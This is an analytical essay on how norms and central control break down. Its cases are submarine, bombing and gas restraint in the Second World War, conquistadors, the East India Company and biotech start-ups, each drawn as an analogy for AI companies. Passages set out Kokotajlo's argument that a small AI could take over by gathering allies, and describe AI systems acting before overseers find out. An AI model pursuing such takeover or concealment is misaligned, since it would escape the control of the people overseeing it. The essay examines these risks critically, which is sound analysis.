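On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. Hitler had ordered his submarines to obey the rules because he hoped to avoid a conflict with Britain and America, and unrestricted submarine attacks had helped bring America into the previous war. The British government called the sinking intentional and took defensive measures, some of which violated the spirit of the Protocol. As Legro recounts, German submariners cited those measures to their superiors as a reason to drop the restrictions. By October Germany was largely attacking British merchant ships without restriction, and Britain did the same to German ships from the spring of 1940. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl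 Harbor in December 1941.

The limit on bombing gave way in stages. German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily in September 1939, but in the west neither side bombed the other's cities for months. On 14 May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam. The next day the British cabinet allowed its bombers to attack oil plants and railways in the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. On 24 August German aircraft dropped bombs on London, apparently by mistake. British aircraft attacked Berlin the following night, and on 7 September Germany began months of deliberate raids on London. In February 1942 a new British directive made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main target.

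In June 1940 Sir John Dill, the professional head of the British Army, proposed using poison gas against German troops if they landed in England, but Germany never invaded. In December 1943 German bombers hit the Italian port of Bari and sank an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs. The gas injured hundreds of people and killed dozens. The Allies kept the cause quiet, and neither side began to use gas. In July 1944, while German flying bombs were falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on German cities. They advised against it, and he reluctantly gave way.

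This record of restraint covers only combat between the major powers in Europe. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although it had ratified the Protocol, and Japan used gas repeatedly in China from 1937. Neither the Ethiopians nor the Chinese could retaliate with gas. Nazi Germany murdered more than two million people with gas, most of them Jews, in extermination camps, so its restraint on the battlefield did not reflect a general objection to using gas.

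### Legro's explanation

Legro attributes the pattern to organisational culture, which he defines as the assumptions, ideas and beliefs that prescribe how a group should adapt to its surroundings and manage itself. This includes organisational norms and beliefs about what works. The most important part of an armed service's culture is its idea of the right way to win a war.

Such beliefs last because organisations promote people who follow the prevailing norms, and give little authority to those who don't or dismiss them. The norms need not be written down. Legro's example is IBM, which had no written dress policy, although for many years an employee who didn't wear a white shirt and dark suit put his career at risk. A military service also tends to spend on the methods it favours and get better at them, so the neglected ones come to look impractical. In wartime, governments depend heavily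 on the service's judgement, because soldiers have nearly all the expertise, their operations are complicated and there is little time to change plans.

The theory predicts that a service that favours some method of fighting will treat an enemy's accidental use of that method as deliberate, publicise it and point out the advantages of responding. If the method doesn't fit its way of fighting, the service will accept that the use was accidental, hold back information that might raise tensions and try to reassure the enemy.

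Legro tests this on the sinking of the *Athenia* and two other encounters at sea. In September 1939, a British submarine sank another, the *Oxley*, by mistake. That December, a British submarine had the German liner *Bremen* in range and a strong incentive to torpedo it, but the submarine's captain kept to the rules. Legro compares his explanation with three others: "friction", the Prussian strategist Clausewitz's term for the confusion and bad luck of war; the security dilemma, in which each side fears that it will lose out if it doesn't strike first; and traditional organisation theory, which treats all armed services as much alike, eager for freedom of action and inclined to use every means they have practised. The table compares the four predictions with what happened, counting the *Oxley* as a case in which the limit held.

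| Explanation | Prediction for the three encounters | Outcomes it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The limit is equally likely to break in each | Cannot tell them apart |
| Traditional organisation theory | The limit breaks in all three | 1 of 3 |
| Security dilemma | The limit holds in all three, because no submarine would endanger itself by waiting | 2 of 3 |
| Organisational culture | The limit breaks on the German side and holds on the British | 3 of 3 |

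Legro notes that the evening was clear and that Lemp came close enough to see that the *Athenia* had lifeboats and no guns. Lemp claimed that the ship was zigzagging and showing no lights, but neither was true. His orders were unambiguous, and Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, had repeated them by wire that day. But Dönitz had trained his crews to be aggressive and never miss an opportunity, and he had revived the previous war's doctrine of attacking trade. The crews had so little practice in distinguishing between targets that just before the war they needed instructions explaining the rules. The Royal Navy, by contrast, thought little of submarine attacks on trade, either as a weapon or as a threat.

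Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, examined the strength of the norms themselves rather than accidents. He treats an international norm as more robust if it is specific, long-lasting and widely accepted by governments. On these measures the limit on bombing was the weakest, so its collapse is unsurprising. But the submarine rules were at least as robust as the ban on gas. They were more detailed, and every major naval power had accepted them, while two major powers had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas. If robustness alone decided which norms survived, the submarine rules should have lasted at least as long as the ban on gas, but they were the first of the three to collapse.

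Strategic advantage also doesn't explain well why some norms survived and others didn't. Governments thought all three methods were militarily important. Germany began the war with only 26 ocean-going submarines, of which about a third could normally be on station at once, and Dönitz thought he needed 300. Breaking the rules immediately would have brought him a few easy sinkings, at the risk of making an enemy of the United States.

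Organisational culture fits the overall pattern better. Germany's submarine arm wanted to attack trade. The leaders of Britain's air force, independent since 1918, had spent much of the interwar period arguing that bombers could win a war by wrecking the enemy's industry and morale. No major army in Europe had built its way of fighting around gas. Soldiers remembered it from the First World War as a weapon that depended on the wind, contaminated the ground they wanted to cross and forced their own men to fight in masks.

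### How well the explanation holds up

Three encounters are a very small sample. The security dilemma explains only one fewer of them than culture does, and the difference is a single ship sunk by one captain on one evening. Eighteen German submarines were in position around Britain when the war began. Their crews had much the same training, but only Lemp's submarine sank a liner that day (though the others may not have had one in range). Two days later another German captain, Herbert Schultze, sank the British freighter *Royal Sceptre* and sent a second British ship to rescue the crew. Legro concedes that it is hard to prove an accident was not simply an accident. The better evidence for his view is that German submariners afterwards pressed to have the restrictions removed.

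The American Navy is a problem for the theory. Before the war it had trained its submarine captains mainly to work with the battle fleet and attack warships, yet it dropped the rules on submarine warfare on the first day of its war. Its leaders had concluded that Japan could not survive without imports, and after Pearl Harbor few Americans would have objected. Dill's proposal of 1940 is a similar problem, because he was willing to use gas when the alternative seemed to be defeat, even though the army he headed disliked it. Culture may therefore predict an organisation's default behaviour better than its behaviour in an emergency.

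Culture may also just reflect capability. Germany's surface fleet could not match Britain's, so its officers had good reason to believe in submarines. Britain had the larger fleet and lived on imported food, so its admirals had equally good reason to belittle submarines. Legro maintains that military cultures are not simply products of strategic circumstances, and the small size of Dönitz's force supports him up to a point. The difference matters to anyone who wants to preserve a norm, because a culture that only reflects capability would change as soon as the capability did.

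The restraint in using gas has several competing explanations. The most obvious is deterrence, since each side had gas and could drop it on the other's cities. In May 1942 Churchill publicly threatened to retaliate if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Germany had developed nerve agents, which the Allies did not have, but its experts told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. Deterrence surely explains part of the restraint, and it fits the use of gas against Ethiopia and China, which could not retaliate. But Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though both could retaliate in kind. Nor does deterrence easily explain why the United States did not use gas in the last year of the Pacific war, when Japan had little means of striking back at the American mainland. Legro observes that the Allies burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some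 considered gas illegitimate for the same task.

Lack of preparation may also explain the restraint. Both sides had limited stocks of gas early in the war, and the German army relied on horses, which were difficult to protect. This is hard to separate from Legro's explanation, because a service that dislikes a weapon will not spend much on it. Hitler's aversion to gas, which people often trace to his injury by it in 1918, is the weakest explanation. It could at most explain Germany's restraint, and he still presided over the murder of millions by gas.

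Legro claims more broadly that culture had an effect even where theorists least expected it. His *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (1996) describes wartime decisions to use force as "least likely cases" for his theory. If beliefs inside a bureaucracy matter when national survival is at stake, they probably matter in quieter times too. This only partly makes up for the small sample. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that a norm is safest where an organisation's routines and careers do not depend on breaking it. Every major naval power had signed the London Protocol, but a young German submariner's prospects depended on sinking ships. An outsider judging whether a norm will last should therefore look at how the organisation trains and promotes its members, as well as at what its leaders have signed.

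### Units whose purpose is to use a weapon

New weapons often come with new units to operate them, and people in such a unit have little to do if the weapon stays unused. Germany's submarine arm attracted some of the navy's most ambitious and talented officers. Britain's air force had even more at stake, because if bombers were useful only for supporting armies and fleets, there was less reason for a separate air force. Strategic Air Command later similarly built its place in American defence on the atomic bomb.

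A specialised unit does not always get to use its weapon, however. The American army's Chemical Warfare Service, founded in 1918, fought between the wars for its own survival and for gas, but it never released gas on an enemy during the Second World War. Germany's "smoke troops", whose launchers could also fire gas, mainly fired high-explosive rockets. Both units were small, had no independent standing and could be useful in other ways. The Americans, for example, could supply smoke, flamethrowers and incendiary bombs. A new unit is probably most dangerous to a norm when it has prestige, controls its own promotions and has nothing to offer except what the norm forbids.

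The extermination camps are the extreme case. In 1939 Nazi leaders created an organisation, later known as T4, to murder disabled people, and it killed most of its early victims with carbon monoxide. Some of its staff went on to run the camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. Any reluctance the German army had about using gas as a weapon did not restrain an organisation set up to kill civilians.

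Human-level AI would make new units much quicker to create. Dönitz needed years to train crews and build a corps with its own spirit. A government that wanted a unit for sabotaging foreign computer networks could staff it with copies of one AI system as soon as it had enough computers, and the unit would have no older tradition. Its AI workers might have no careers to protect, which would remove one of the pressures that Legro describes, but their training might create a similar pressure. The German crews had years of training in aggression and a late order to be careful, and on Legro's reading Lemp followed the training rather than the order. An organisation that trained its AI systems to win and added limits afterwards as instructions would be taking a similar risk. Career pressure could still cause an AI company's published safety pledge to fail if its human staff won promotion mainly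 by releasing more powerful models.

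## Conquistadors and chartered companies: new organisations with the power of states

Dönitz's submariners served a state that had created their unit and could reach it by radio. In the three centuries after Columbus, European states had much less control over many of the people who conquered in their name. Ocean navigation had given Europeans access to silver, spices and rich empires, but their monarchs lacked the money and officials to exploit these opportunities themselves. New organisations did it instead, at first small bands of adventurers and later trading companies with armies.

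### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba to Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, having borrowed heavily to equip them. The governor of Cuba tried to cancel his command before he left, and in 1520 sent a larger force to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited most of its men. By August 1521 he and his local allies had taken Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro, who had a royal licence to conquer Peru, had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) quotes the historian Henry Kamen, who writes that Spain used no army of its own for these conquests. Small groups of adventurers seized territory, and the crown then tried to bring them under control.

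An indebted settler will accept far worse odds on an expedition to an unknown continent than a king with a secure throne will, because the settler has much less to lose.

Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster who argued that a short lead might be decisive, uses these conquests as precedents for a takeover by AI. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from 2020, he argues that a newcomer can take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined, though people often assume otherwise. The Spaniards had better weapons, but their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth. He describes conquest as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey you. A conqueror wins one battle, gains allies and uses them in the next, until enough people expect him to win that joining him looks like the safe choice.

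Critics answer that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, months before the final siege, and an epidemic had probably killed an earlier Inca emperor, starting the war of succession that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo replies that Afonso de Albuquerque, his third case, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513 without help from disease. He also argues that disease could have reduced the American empires' strength by at most 90 per cent, so an army that beat an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. But this arithmetic treats strength as proportional to population, and an empire that loses its rulers and commanders may lose a much larger share of its strength than of its population.

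Another objection, from an anonymous commenter on Grace's post, is that local rebels joined the Spaniards in large numbers, wrongly expecting to keep their advantage afterwards. Kokotajlo agreed about the allies (he elsewhere estimates that they made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army) and replied that an AI could find allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge of the winners. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the conquest a precedent for a small group taking power through a coalition rather than alone. The five hundred Spaniards ended up leading the Aztec Empire's enemies, some of whom, such as the Tlaxcalans, kept a favoured status under Spanish rule. The Spaniards also governed through local elites for years, so their early control was incomplete.

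The conquistadors we remember are also a selected sample, because they are the ones who succeeded. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. If many reckless groups try, a few may succeed even when each has poor odds. The crown could claim the winnings while private adventurers bore most of the losses.

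The crown regained control fairly quickly. The first viceroy of Mexico arrived in 1535, 14 years after the fall of Tenochtitlan. In Peru, settlers led by Pizarro's brother Gonzalo killed the first viceroy in 1546, and royal forces defeated them in 1548, 16 years after Atahualpa's capture.

### Charters, permanent capital and private armies

The English and Dutch built more durable organisations. Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600, and the Dutch government chartered the Dutch East India Company (VOC) in 1602. Both became company-states, meaning trading companies that also raised armies, made treaties and governed territory.

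A charter gave a company's investors a monopoly on trade between their home country and part of the world. Over time, the companies also gained the right to build forts, found colonies, collect taxes, coin money and try criminals. They could make war and peace with non-European rulers. European governments had delegated similar powers to crusading orders, merchant guilds and others since the Middle Ages, so the arrangement seemed less strange then than it does now.

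The companies' way of raising capital was newer. Merchants had usually pooled money for a single voyage and divided the proceeds when the ships came home, so one shipwreck could end a venture. They were also liable for its debts with everything they owned. The VOC, and the English company from 1657, kept a permanent stock of capital and limited each investor's loss to the value of his shares. An investor who wanted his money back had to sell his shares to someone else. This "patient" capital, as Phillips and Sharman call it, let the companies survive failed voyages, wait out low prices and pay for forts that might take years to become profitable.

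The companies' own forces also made protection cheaper. An unarmed merchant in the Indian Ocean had to pay someone else to keep pirates and hostile rulers away. The companies protected themselves and used the same ships to attack competitors. An early VOC governor-general wrote that "trade without war or war without trade" could not be maintained. In the seventeenth century no other navy in the Indian or Pacific Ocean was as strong as the VOC's, and the company took Malacca, Ceylon and the Spice Islands from Portugal.

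The Portuguese crown ran its Asian empire directly, and its experience shows why a state could be worse than a company at controlling distant employees. Its officials served for three years, had no stake in the crown's revenue and diverted as much of it as they could. The king still had to pay for defence, so his forces were short of money when the Dutch attacked. The English East India Company let its employees trade on their own account within Asia and own its shares. The Hudson's Bay Company, which traded furs in North America, used bonuses and detailed accounts, searched ships and opened private letters. These measures didn't end corruption, but they gave employees more reason to want their company to prosper.

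The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal tried to copy the companies and failed, because they would not give up control. French kings promised investors a secure monopoly and the right to manage their own business, then broke both promises. The shares were so unattractive that nobles could buy them instead of paying fines. In the countries where companies succeeded, governments let merchants run them.

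### How a trading firm came to govern Bengal

The English company held little land in India for its first 150 years, but it was willing to use force. In the 1680s, under its chairman Josiah Child, it went to war with the Mughal Empire, whose ruler had about 100 million subjects and hundreds of thousands of cavalry. The company lost, and had to apologise and pay a fine to resume trading. It was peaceful over the next half-century more because it was likely to lose another war than because of any norm against conquest.

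The odds improved as the Mughal Empire broke up after 1707. The English and French companies fought each other in southern India in the 1740s and 1750s, trained Indian soldiers in European infantry tactics and learned to sell military support to rival princes. In 1756 the nawab of Bengal, who ruled the richest Mughal province, captured the English company's settlement at Calcutta. The company's officials in Madras sent Robert Clive, who retook it and then joined a plot to replace the nawab with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive's army of about 3,000 faced perhaps 50,000 soldiers, many of whom stood aside as arranged. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the company about £2.5 million and Clive about £234,000.

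Plassey made the company the power behind Bengal's ruler, and eight years later, after another war, it became a government itself. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Land taxes gradually replaced trade as its main income, and it spent most of the money on soldiers. Common estimates put its army at about 260,000 men in 1803, roughly twice the size of Britain's. The army was probably largest just before the revolt of 1857. Counts for that time range from about 280,000 to 350,000, depending on whether they include auxiliaries and the British government's regiments in India. The company came to rule about a fifth of the world's population.

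### Why employees took risks that the directors would have refused

The company's 24 directors in London usually had good reasons to dislike conquest, which was expensive, interrupted trade, and could lose them everything they had in India if it ended in defeat. In 1768 they wrote to Bengal that they wanted no more territory in that part of India, because each acquisition would lead to another. But a letter took about six months to arrive by sail, so their employees could start and finish a war before the directors heard about it.

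The earlier formula for a purely calculating organisation shows how this changed the company's appetite for risk. An attack is worthwhile only if the chance of winning exceeds *L* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from victory and *L* is the loss from defeat. The company gained £2.5 million from Plassey. If defeat would have cost it £5 million, the directors should have approved an attack only if the chance of winning was above 67 per cent. An employee who stood to gain Clive's £234,000 from victory and lose £50,000 of future earnings from defeat should have attacked whenever the chance was above 18 per cent.

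The two losses are invented, and a man who expected to die in a defeat would put his own loss much higher. With these numbers, the employee fights against his employers' interests whenever the chance of winning is between 18 and 67 per cent. The company would look much bolder to an outsider because the decision had moved to people with more to gain and less to lose, even though neither its directors nor its employees had changed their attitude to risk.

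The political scientist Nicholas Anderson studies conquests of this kind in *Inadvertent Expansion*, his term for when people on the frontier of a state or empire seize territory without the capital's permission. He argues that this becomes possible when people on the frontier know things that leaders in the capital don't, and the two groups want different things. Frontier officials see local threats and opportunities, while leaders at home also have to consider other powers, budgets and domestic politics. Frontier officials may also take more risks because they expect the capital to rescue them.

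The usual remedies worked badly. Leaders could not vet everyone they sent to remote and unpopular posts, or watch them from thousands of miles away. They could threaten punishment, but a successful conqueror often came home a hero. In Clive's time, company employees could also help choose the directors they were supposed to answer to. Anyone with £500 of company stock could vote in elections for directors, and employees who returned rich from India bought shares and campaigned, as Clive did in the 1760s.

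Once an agent had taken territory, his superiors often kept it. They had already spent most of the money and effort needed to acquire it, the public tended to support its countrymen, and withdrawal looked humiliating. Anderson finds that leaders were more likely to refuse territory when keeping it risked economic isolation or war with a serious opponent. In 1843 British forces under General Charles Napier conquered Sind, in what is now Pakistan, without authorisation from London. The governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, told Queen Victoria that in India "to exist we must continue to be supreme". The East India Company's directors recalled Ellenborough the next year, but Britain kept Sind.

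The gains could also change what people in London wanted. News of the *diwani* pushed up the company's share price, and in 1766 the shareholders voted to raise the dividend from 6 to 10 per cent. They had not ordered the conquest, but they now depended on its revenue. Their norms probably changed after the conquest, as they came to regard this income as normal even though they would not have gone to war to obtain it.

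The story of cautious directors and reckless employees is open to doubt. Welsch (2010), in *Forging the Conqueror's Sword*, an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, observes that early historians had a motive for telling it, since it distanced London from the conquest. Child's war against the Mughals also began with the leadership in London. Slow communication explains why the directors could not stop a war, but doesn't prove they would always have wanted to.

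### How long the state took to regain control

The Bengal taxes soon stopped covering the costs of government and war. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed millions of people by most estimates and damaged the company's reputation in Britain. In 1772, amid a wider financial crisis, the company ran short of cash and asked the government for help. The government lent it £1.4 million, and Parliament used the occasion to pass the Regulating Act.

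| Year | Change in control | Years since Plassey |
|---|---|---|
| 1757 | The company's candidate becomes nawab of Bengal | 0 |
| 1765 | The company gains the right to tax Bengal | 8 |
| 1773 | The Regulating Act creates a governor-general and gives ministers access to important correspondence | 16 |
| 1784 | Pitt's India Act puts the directors under a government board | 27 |
| 1813 | Parliament ends most of the monopoly on trade with India | 56 |
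| 1833 | Parliament ends the company's remaining trade | 76 |
| 1858 | The Crown takes over the government of India | 101 |

The state therefore took 85 years to go from its first major law to direct rule, or 101 years counting from Plassey. The Spanish crown took 14 to 16 years to install its own government in Mexico and Peru. A likely reason, according to Phillips and Sharman, is that Spain treated its adventurers as a temporary measure, while the English and Dutch treated company-states as a lasting alternative to state rule.

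The figure of 85 years overstates how long the company was independent, because ministers could direct its policy after the first 11. The Regulating Act had been weak. The governor-general's own council could outvote him, and in 1775 the company's government in Bombay entered a war against the Maratha states without his permission. Pitt's India Act of 1784 set up a six-man Board of Control, which saw all the company's papers and sent the directors orders that they had to obey in practice. The act also reduced the independence of Bombay and Madras and declared schemes of conquest "repugnant to the wish, the honour and the policy of this nation".

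Most of the conquest of India happened after that declaration. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, defeated Mysore and fought the Marathas, partly out of fear of French influence. The directors resented the debts he ran up, while ministers supported him for much of his term. By the mid-1850s, according to World History Encyclopedia, the company had conquered two-thirds of the subcontinent. Public control made the company more answerable to Britain, but its neighbours were no safer, because the state had larger ambitions than most shareholders and more money to pursue them.

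Parliament moved slowly partly because the arrangement was useful to it. In 1767 the company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its stock. The government also had no staff who could run Bengal. But the company's charter came up for renewal, and ministers could change the terms each time without having to confiscate anything. The East India Company Act 1793, for example, extended the monopoly for only 20 years from March 1794, and allowed Parliament to end it after that on three years' notice.

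The company had conquered an empire with soldiers whose loyalty it could not take for granted. In May 1857 Indian soldiers in its Bengal army mutinied, and the revolt spread across much of northern India. The company survived only with the help of British government troops, and Parliament responded by abolishing its rule the following year.

### Why company-states declined

Phillips and Sharman give two main reasons for the decline of company-states. Conquest made them less profitable, because governing large populations cost more than running a chain of ports, and wars with well-armed neighbours cost more still. For most of the eighteenth century the VOC's administrative costs exceeded its income from trade, and by 1800 it was bankrupt. States also became much better at the same work. They built professional bureaucracies, recruited colonial officials by examination and suppressed piracy,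 so merchants no longer needed their own navies.

The need for profit could also limit ambition. The Dutch West India Company captured about half of Portuguese Brazil from 1630, but powerful directors and shareholders from Amsterdam came to think that peace would be more profitable than war. The company lost the colony in the 1650s. Its investors had restrained a company that already had an army, which the East India Company's investors in London seldom managed to do in India.

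European governments tried to revive company-states in the late nineteenth century, sometimes copying the old charters word for word. The German companies in Africa and New Guinea and the British East Africa Company collapsed within a few years. Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company lasted longer but made losses. Company-states had prospered when a new opportunity was large and states were too weak to exploit it themselves, but by then states were strong enough to do so.

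### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

The most obvious difference is that company-states got their monopolies, their courts and their right to make war from charters that the government could amend. An AI company needs no charter to build a powerful system. It therefore starts without legal authority over anyone, which makes it weaker than the East India Company, but its government also can't demand concessions when a charter comes up for renewal. Whether governments would take over AI companies anyway depends on the public bodies and powers that governments have now.

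The East India Company also did most of its fighting thousands of miles from the government that could dissolve it. It never had to overpower Britain to grow, and its victims had no vote in Parliament. An AI company seeking a decisive strategic advantage would have to overcome its own government much earlier, or have that government's support.

Communication has changed even more. Anderson counts 258 territorial expansions by great powers between 1816 and 2014, and reports in *Inadvertent Expansion* that nearly one in four were unauthorised. Unauthorised expansions were significantly more common in places without a telegraph connection, even after allowing for distance and time. Shortly before an official in southern Africa started the 1879 war with the Zulu kingdom, a British colonial secretary complained, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph". The directors of an AI company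 can reach any employee, and switch off most of the company's computers, within minutes.

However, fast messages are not enough to give leaders control. The last case on Anderson's list is Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931, when Tokyo could not make its army obey despite being able to telegraph it. Leaders also relied on frontier officials for most of what they knew about the frontier, and the officials could leave things out. The directors of a company run largely by AI systems might depend on those systems for their reports in the same way. What matters would then be how much the systems can do before people find out, which could be a lot in a single day even if every message arrives instantly.

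## Gene splicing, embryo editing and solar geoengineering: start-ups that do what established bodies will not

The chartered companies did work that their governments wanted but could not afford. In three more recent fields, established organisations had the skill to take a risky step but held back because of caution, rules or public opposition, and new companies entered the field. The three are gene splicing in the 1970s, and human embryo editing and the dimming of sunlight today. If founders can always start another organisation, restraint by existing ones may do little to prevent risky projects.

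### The race to make human insulin

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one species into the DNA of another. They typically put a foreign gene into a bacterium, which copied the gene as it multiplied. Some of them worried about accidentally creating a new disease, for example by giving a common gut bacterium genes from a tumour virus. In 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions to match the estimated danger.

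The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory with careful habits (P1) to a sealed one with airlocks and filtered air (P4). Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The guidelines applied to scientists funded by the NIH, and other federal agencies adopted them too. Private companies could lawfully ignore them unless their state or city had its own rules, though many later chose to submit their work for approval. According to *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983), work on insulin began before there were any federal guidelines for large-scale or commercial use.

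Insulin was an obvious first product, because diabetics depended on a limited supply from pigs and cows. Eli Lilly, the main American producer, had contracts with two research teams by 1977, according to the US National Science Foundation. Three groups did most of the genetic work.

| Group | Where it got the gene | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) | Copied it from rat cells | Cloned the rat gene in 1977 |
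| Harvard | Copied it from rat cells, then tried human cells | Bacteria that made a precursor of rat insulin in 1978 |
| Genentech and City of Hope, a research hospital near Los Angeles | Built it from chemicals | Bacteria that made human insulin in August 1978 |

The guidelines treated DNA from human cells as especially risky, because a sample might contain unknown stretches such as dormant viruses. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard therefore needed P4 containment to clone the human gene. In September 1978 some of the team went to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, a British government centre for research on biological weapons. They worked there for several weeks but cloned the wrong gene, because rat DNA had contaminated their samples.

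Genentech's partners avoided the problem by making the DNA themselves. Synthetic DNA contained only what its makers put there, so it needed much less containment. Insulin's two chains contain 51 amino acids, each specified by three letters of DNA, so the two genes needed only 153 letters plus start and stop signals. Chemists already knew the order of the amino acids. The partners assembled the genes from short pieces, put each gene into a different batch of bacteria, and joined the two chains that the bacteria made. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* dates the success to August 1978, before the Harvard team had begun its work in England.

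The rules slowed Gilbert's team down. Without them, it could have started on the human gene at Harvard, perhaps a year earlier. But it would still have had to copy the gene from scarce human tissue, and its bacteria would have made a precursor that needed further processing. The contamination was a technical accident, although a short visit to an unfamiliar laboratory may have made it more likely. Genentech's method would have been a good one under any rules. Using it didn't require a company either, since the chemists who made the DNA worked at City of Hope, a nonprofit.

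Genentech's more important contribution was that it wanted a product and funded the work. Herbert Boyer, a UCSF biochemist, and Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist, founded the company in 1976. The NIH had refused to fund a trial of the method on a smaller hormone, so Genentech funded it. The National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) likewise attributes the company's success to how its goals differed from those of university departments, where a professor could gain as much from understanding the gene as from selling the hormone. According to *Cloning Insulin*, the company's own account, the scientist Dennis Kleid told Swanson that bacteria could not produce enough insulin to sell, but Swanson refused to accept that it was impossible.

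Established institutions also broke the rules at times. Early in 1977 a UCSF scientist cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The breach seems to have been inadvertent. The laboratory repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was technically inferior and less safe, and announced the result that May without mentioning the breach. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* discusses this case and recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard that lacked a required agreement with the NIH. It also covers Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who used recombinant DNA on patients in Israel and Italy in 1980 without his own university's approval. The Harvard Crimson reported in November 1978 that critics had doubts about the speed of the insulin work and possible shortcuts, and that they pointed to a group with an Eli Lilly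 contract.

Insulin is therefore only weak evidence that start-ups win by escaping rules. Genentech won mainly because it had a better technique and a single commercial goal, and the technique happened to make the rules easy to follow. The NIH loosened its guidelines substantially in December 1978, and regulators approved the new insulin in 1982. By then Gilbert had helped to found Biogen. New organisations often consist of people from the old ones, as AI companies later did, so the same scientists may behave differently once they have investors and a product.

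### Companies that want to edit embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Changes to an embryo's genes, including mistakes, can pass to all later generations. Scientists around the world called for a moratorium, and the World Health Organization described editing embryos as irresponsible, as Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026) reports. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

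He Jiankui was a university researcher who also had his own companies, but he acted without an investor-backed firm devoted to making edited babies. Such firms began to appear a few years later. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that Bootstrap Bio, then about 18 months old, was raising money for technology that might eliminate inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits. In 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics, whose name is a comparison between its likely effect on society and that of the atomic bomb. According to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, it closed in March 2026 after what Tie called a conflict between its founders, and she started Origin Genomics.

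The best-funded of these companies is Preventive, in San Francisco, which has raised about $30 million. Business Standard (2025) names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, among its backers. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company will not bring an edited baby to term before research has shown the method to be safe. KQED reported that he also denied a claim that the company's executives had already identified an interested couple. He has suggested that embryo editing could one day cost as little as $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle.

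Neither Preventive nor Origin has announced a pregnancy. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin's laboratory in New York, where scientists test gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited disorders. Since 2015 Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Tie hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban.

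A second American law helps explain why companies do this work. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal, but not private, money from research that destroys embryos. Like the 1976 guidelines, the rule mostly restrains people who depend on the government, and anyone with a rich backer can legally continue. Some university researchers still do such work. In June 2026 a team from universities and industry, led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University, reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, to correct harmful variants in human embryos. The Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns against designer babies, notes that their paper ended with a caveat about clinical use.

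So far the companies have obeyed the law but broken a norm about which goals are acceptable. Before 2018 few scientists would have said publicly that they were building a business to edit future children. The companies have promised to wait for proof of safety, which is easy while American law would stop them anyway. The promise would be better tested if another country offered them permission. Preventive has been looking at other jurisdictions, and NPR quotes the bioethicist R. Alta Charo as fearing "genome-editing tourism". Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, worries that Origin will rush, make a mistake and set back the whole field. One company's appetite for risk would then harm more careful ones.

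### Dimming the sun

Large volcanic eruptions can cool the Earth by putting sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. Mount Pinatubo, which erupted in the Philippines in 1991, released some 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Stratospheric aerosol injection would do this deliberately. It would not remove carbon dioxide, and it could change regional rainfall in ways that climate models cannot predict well.

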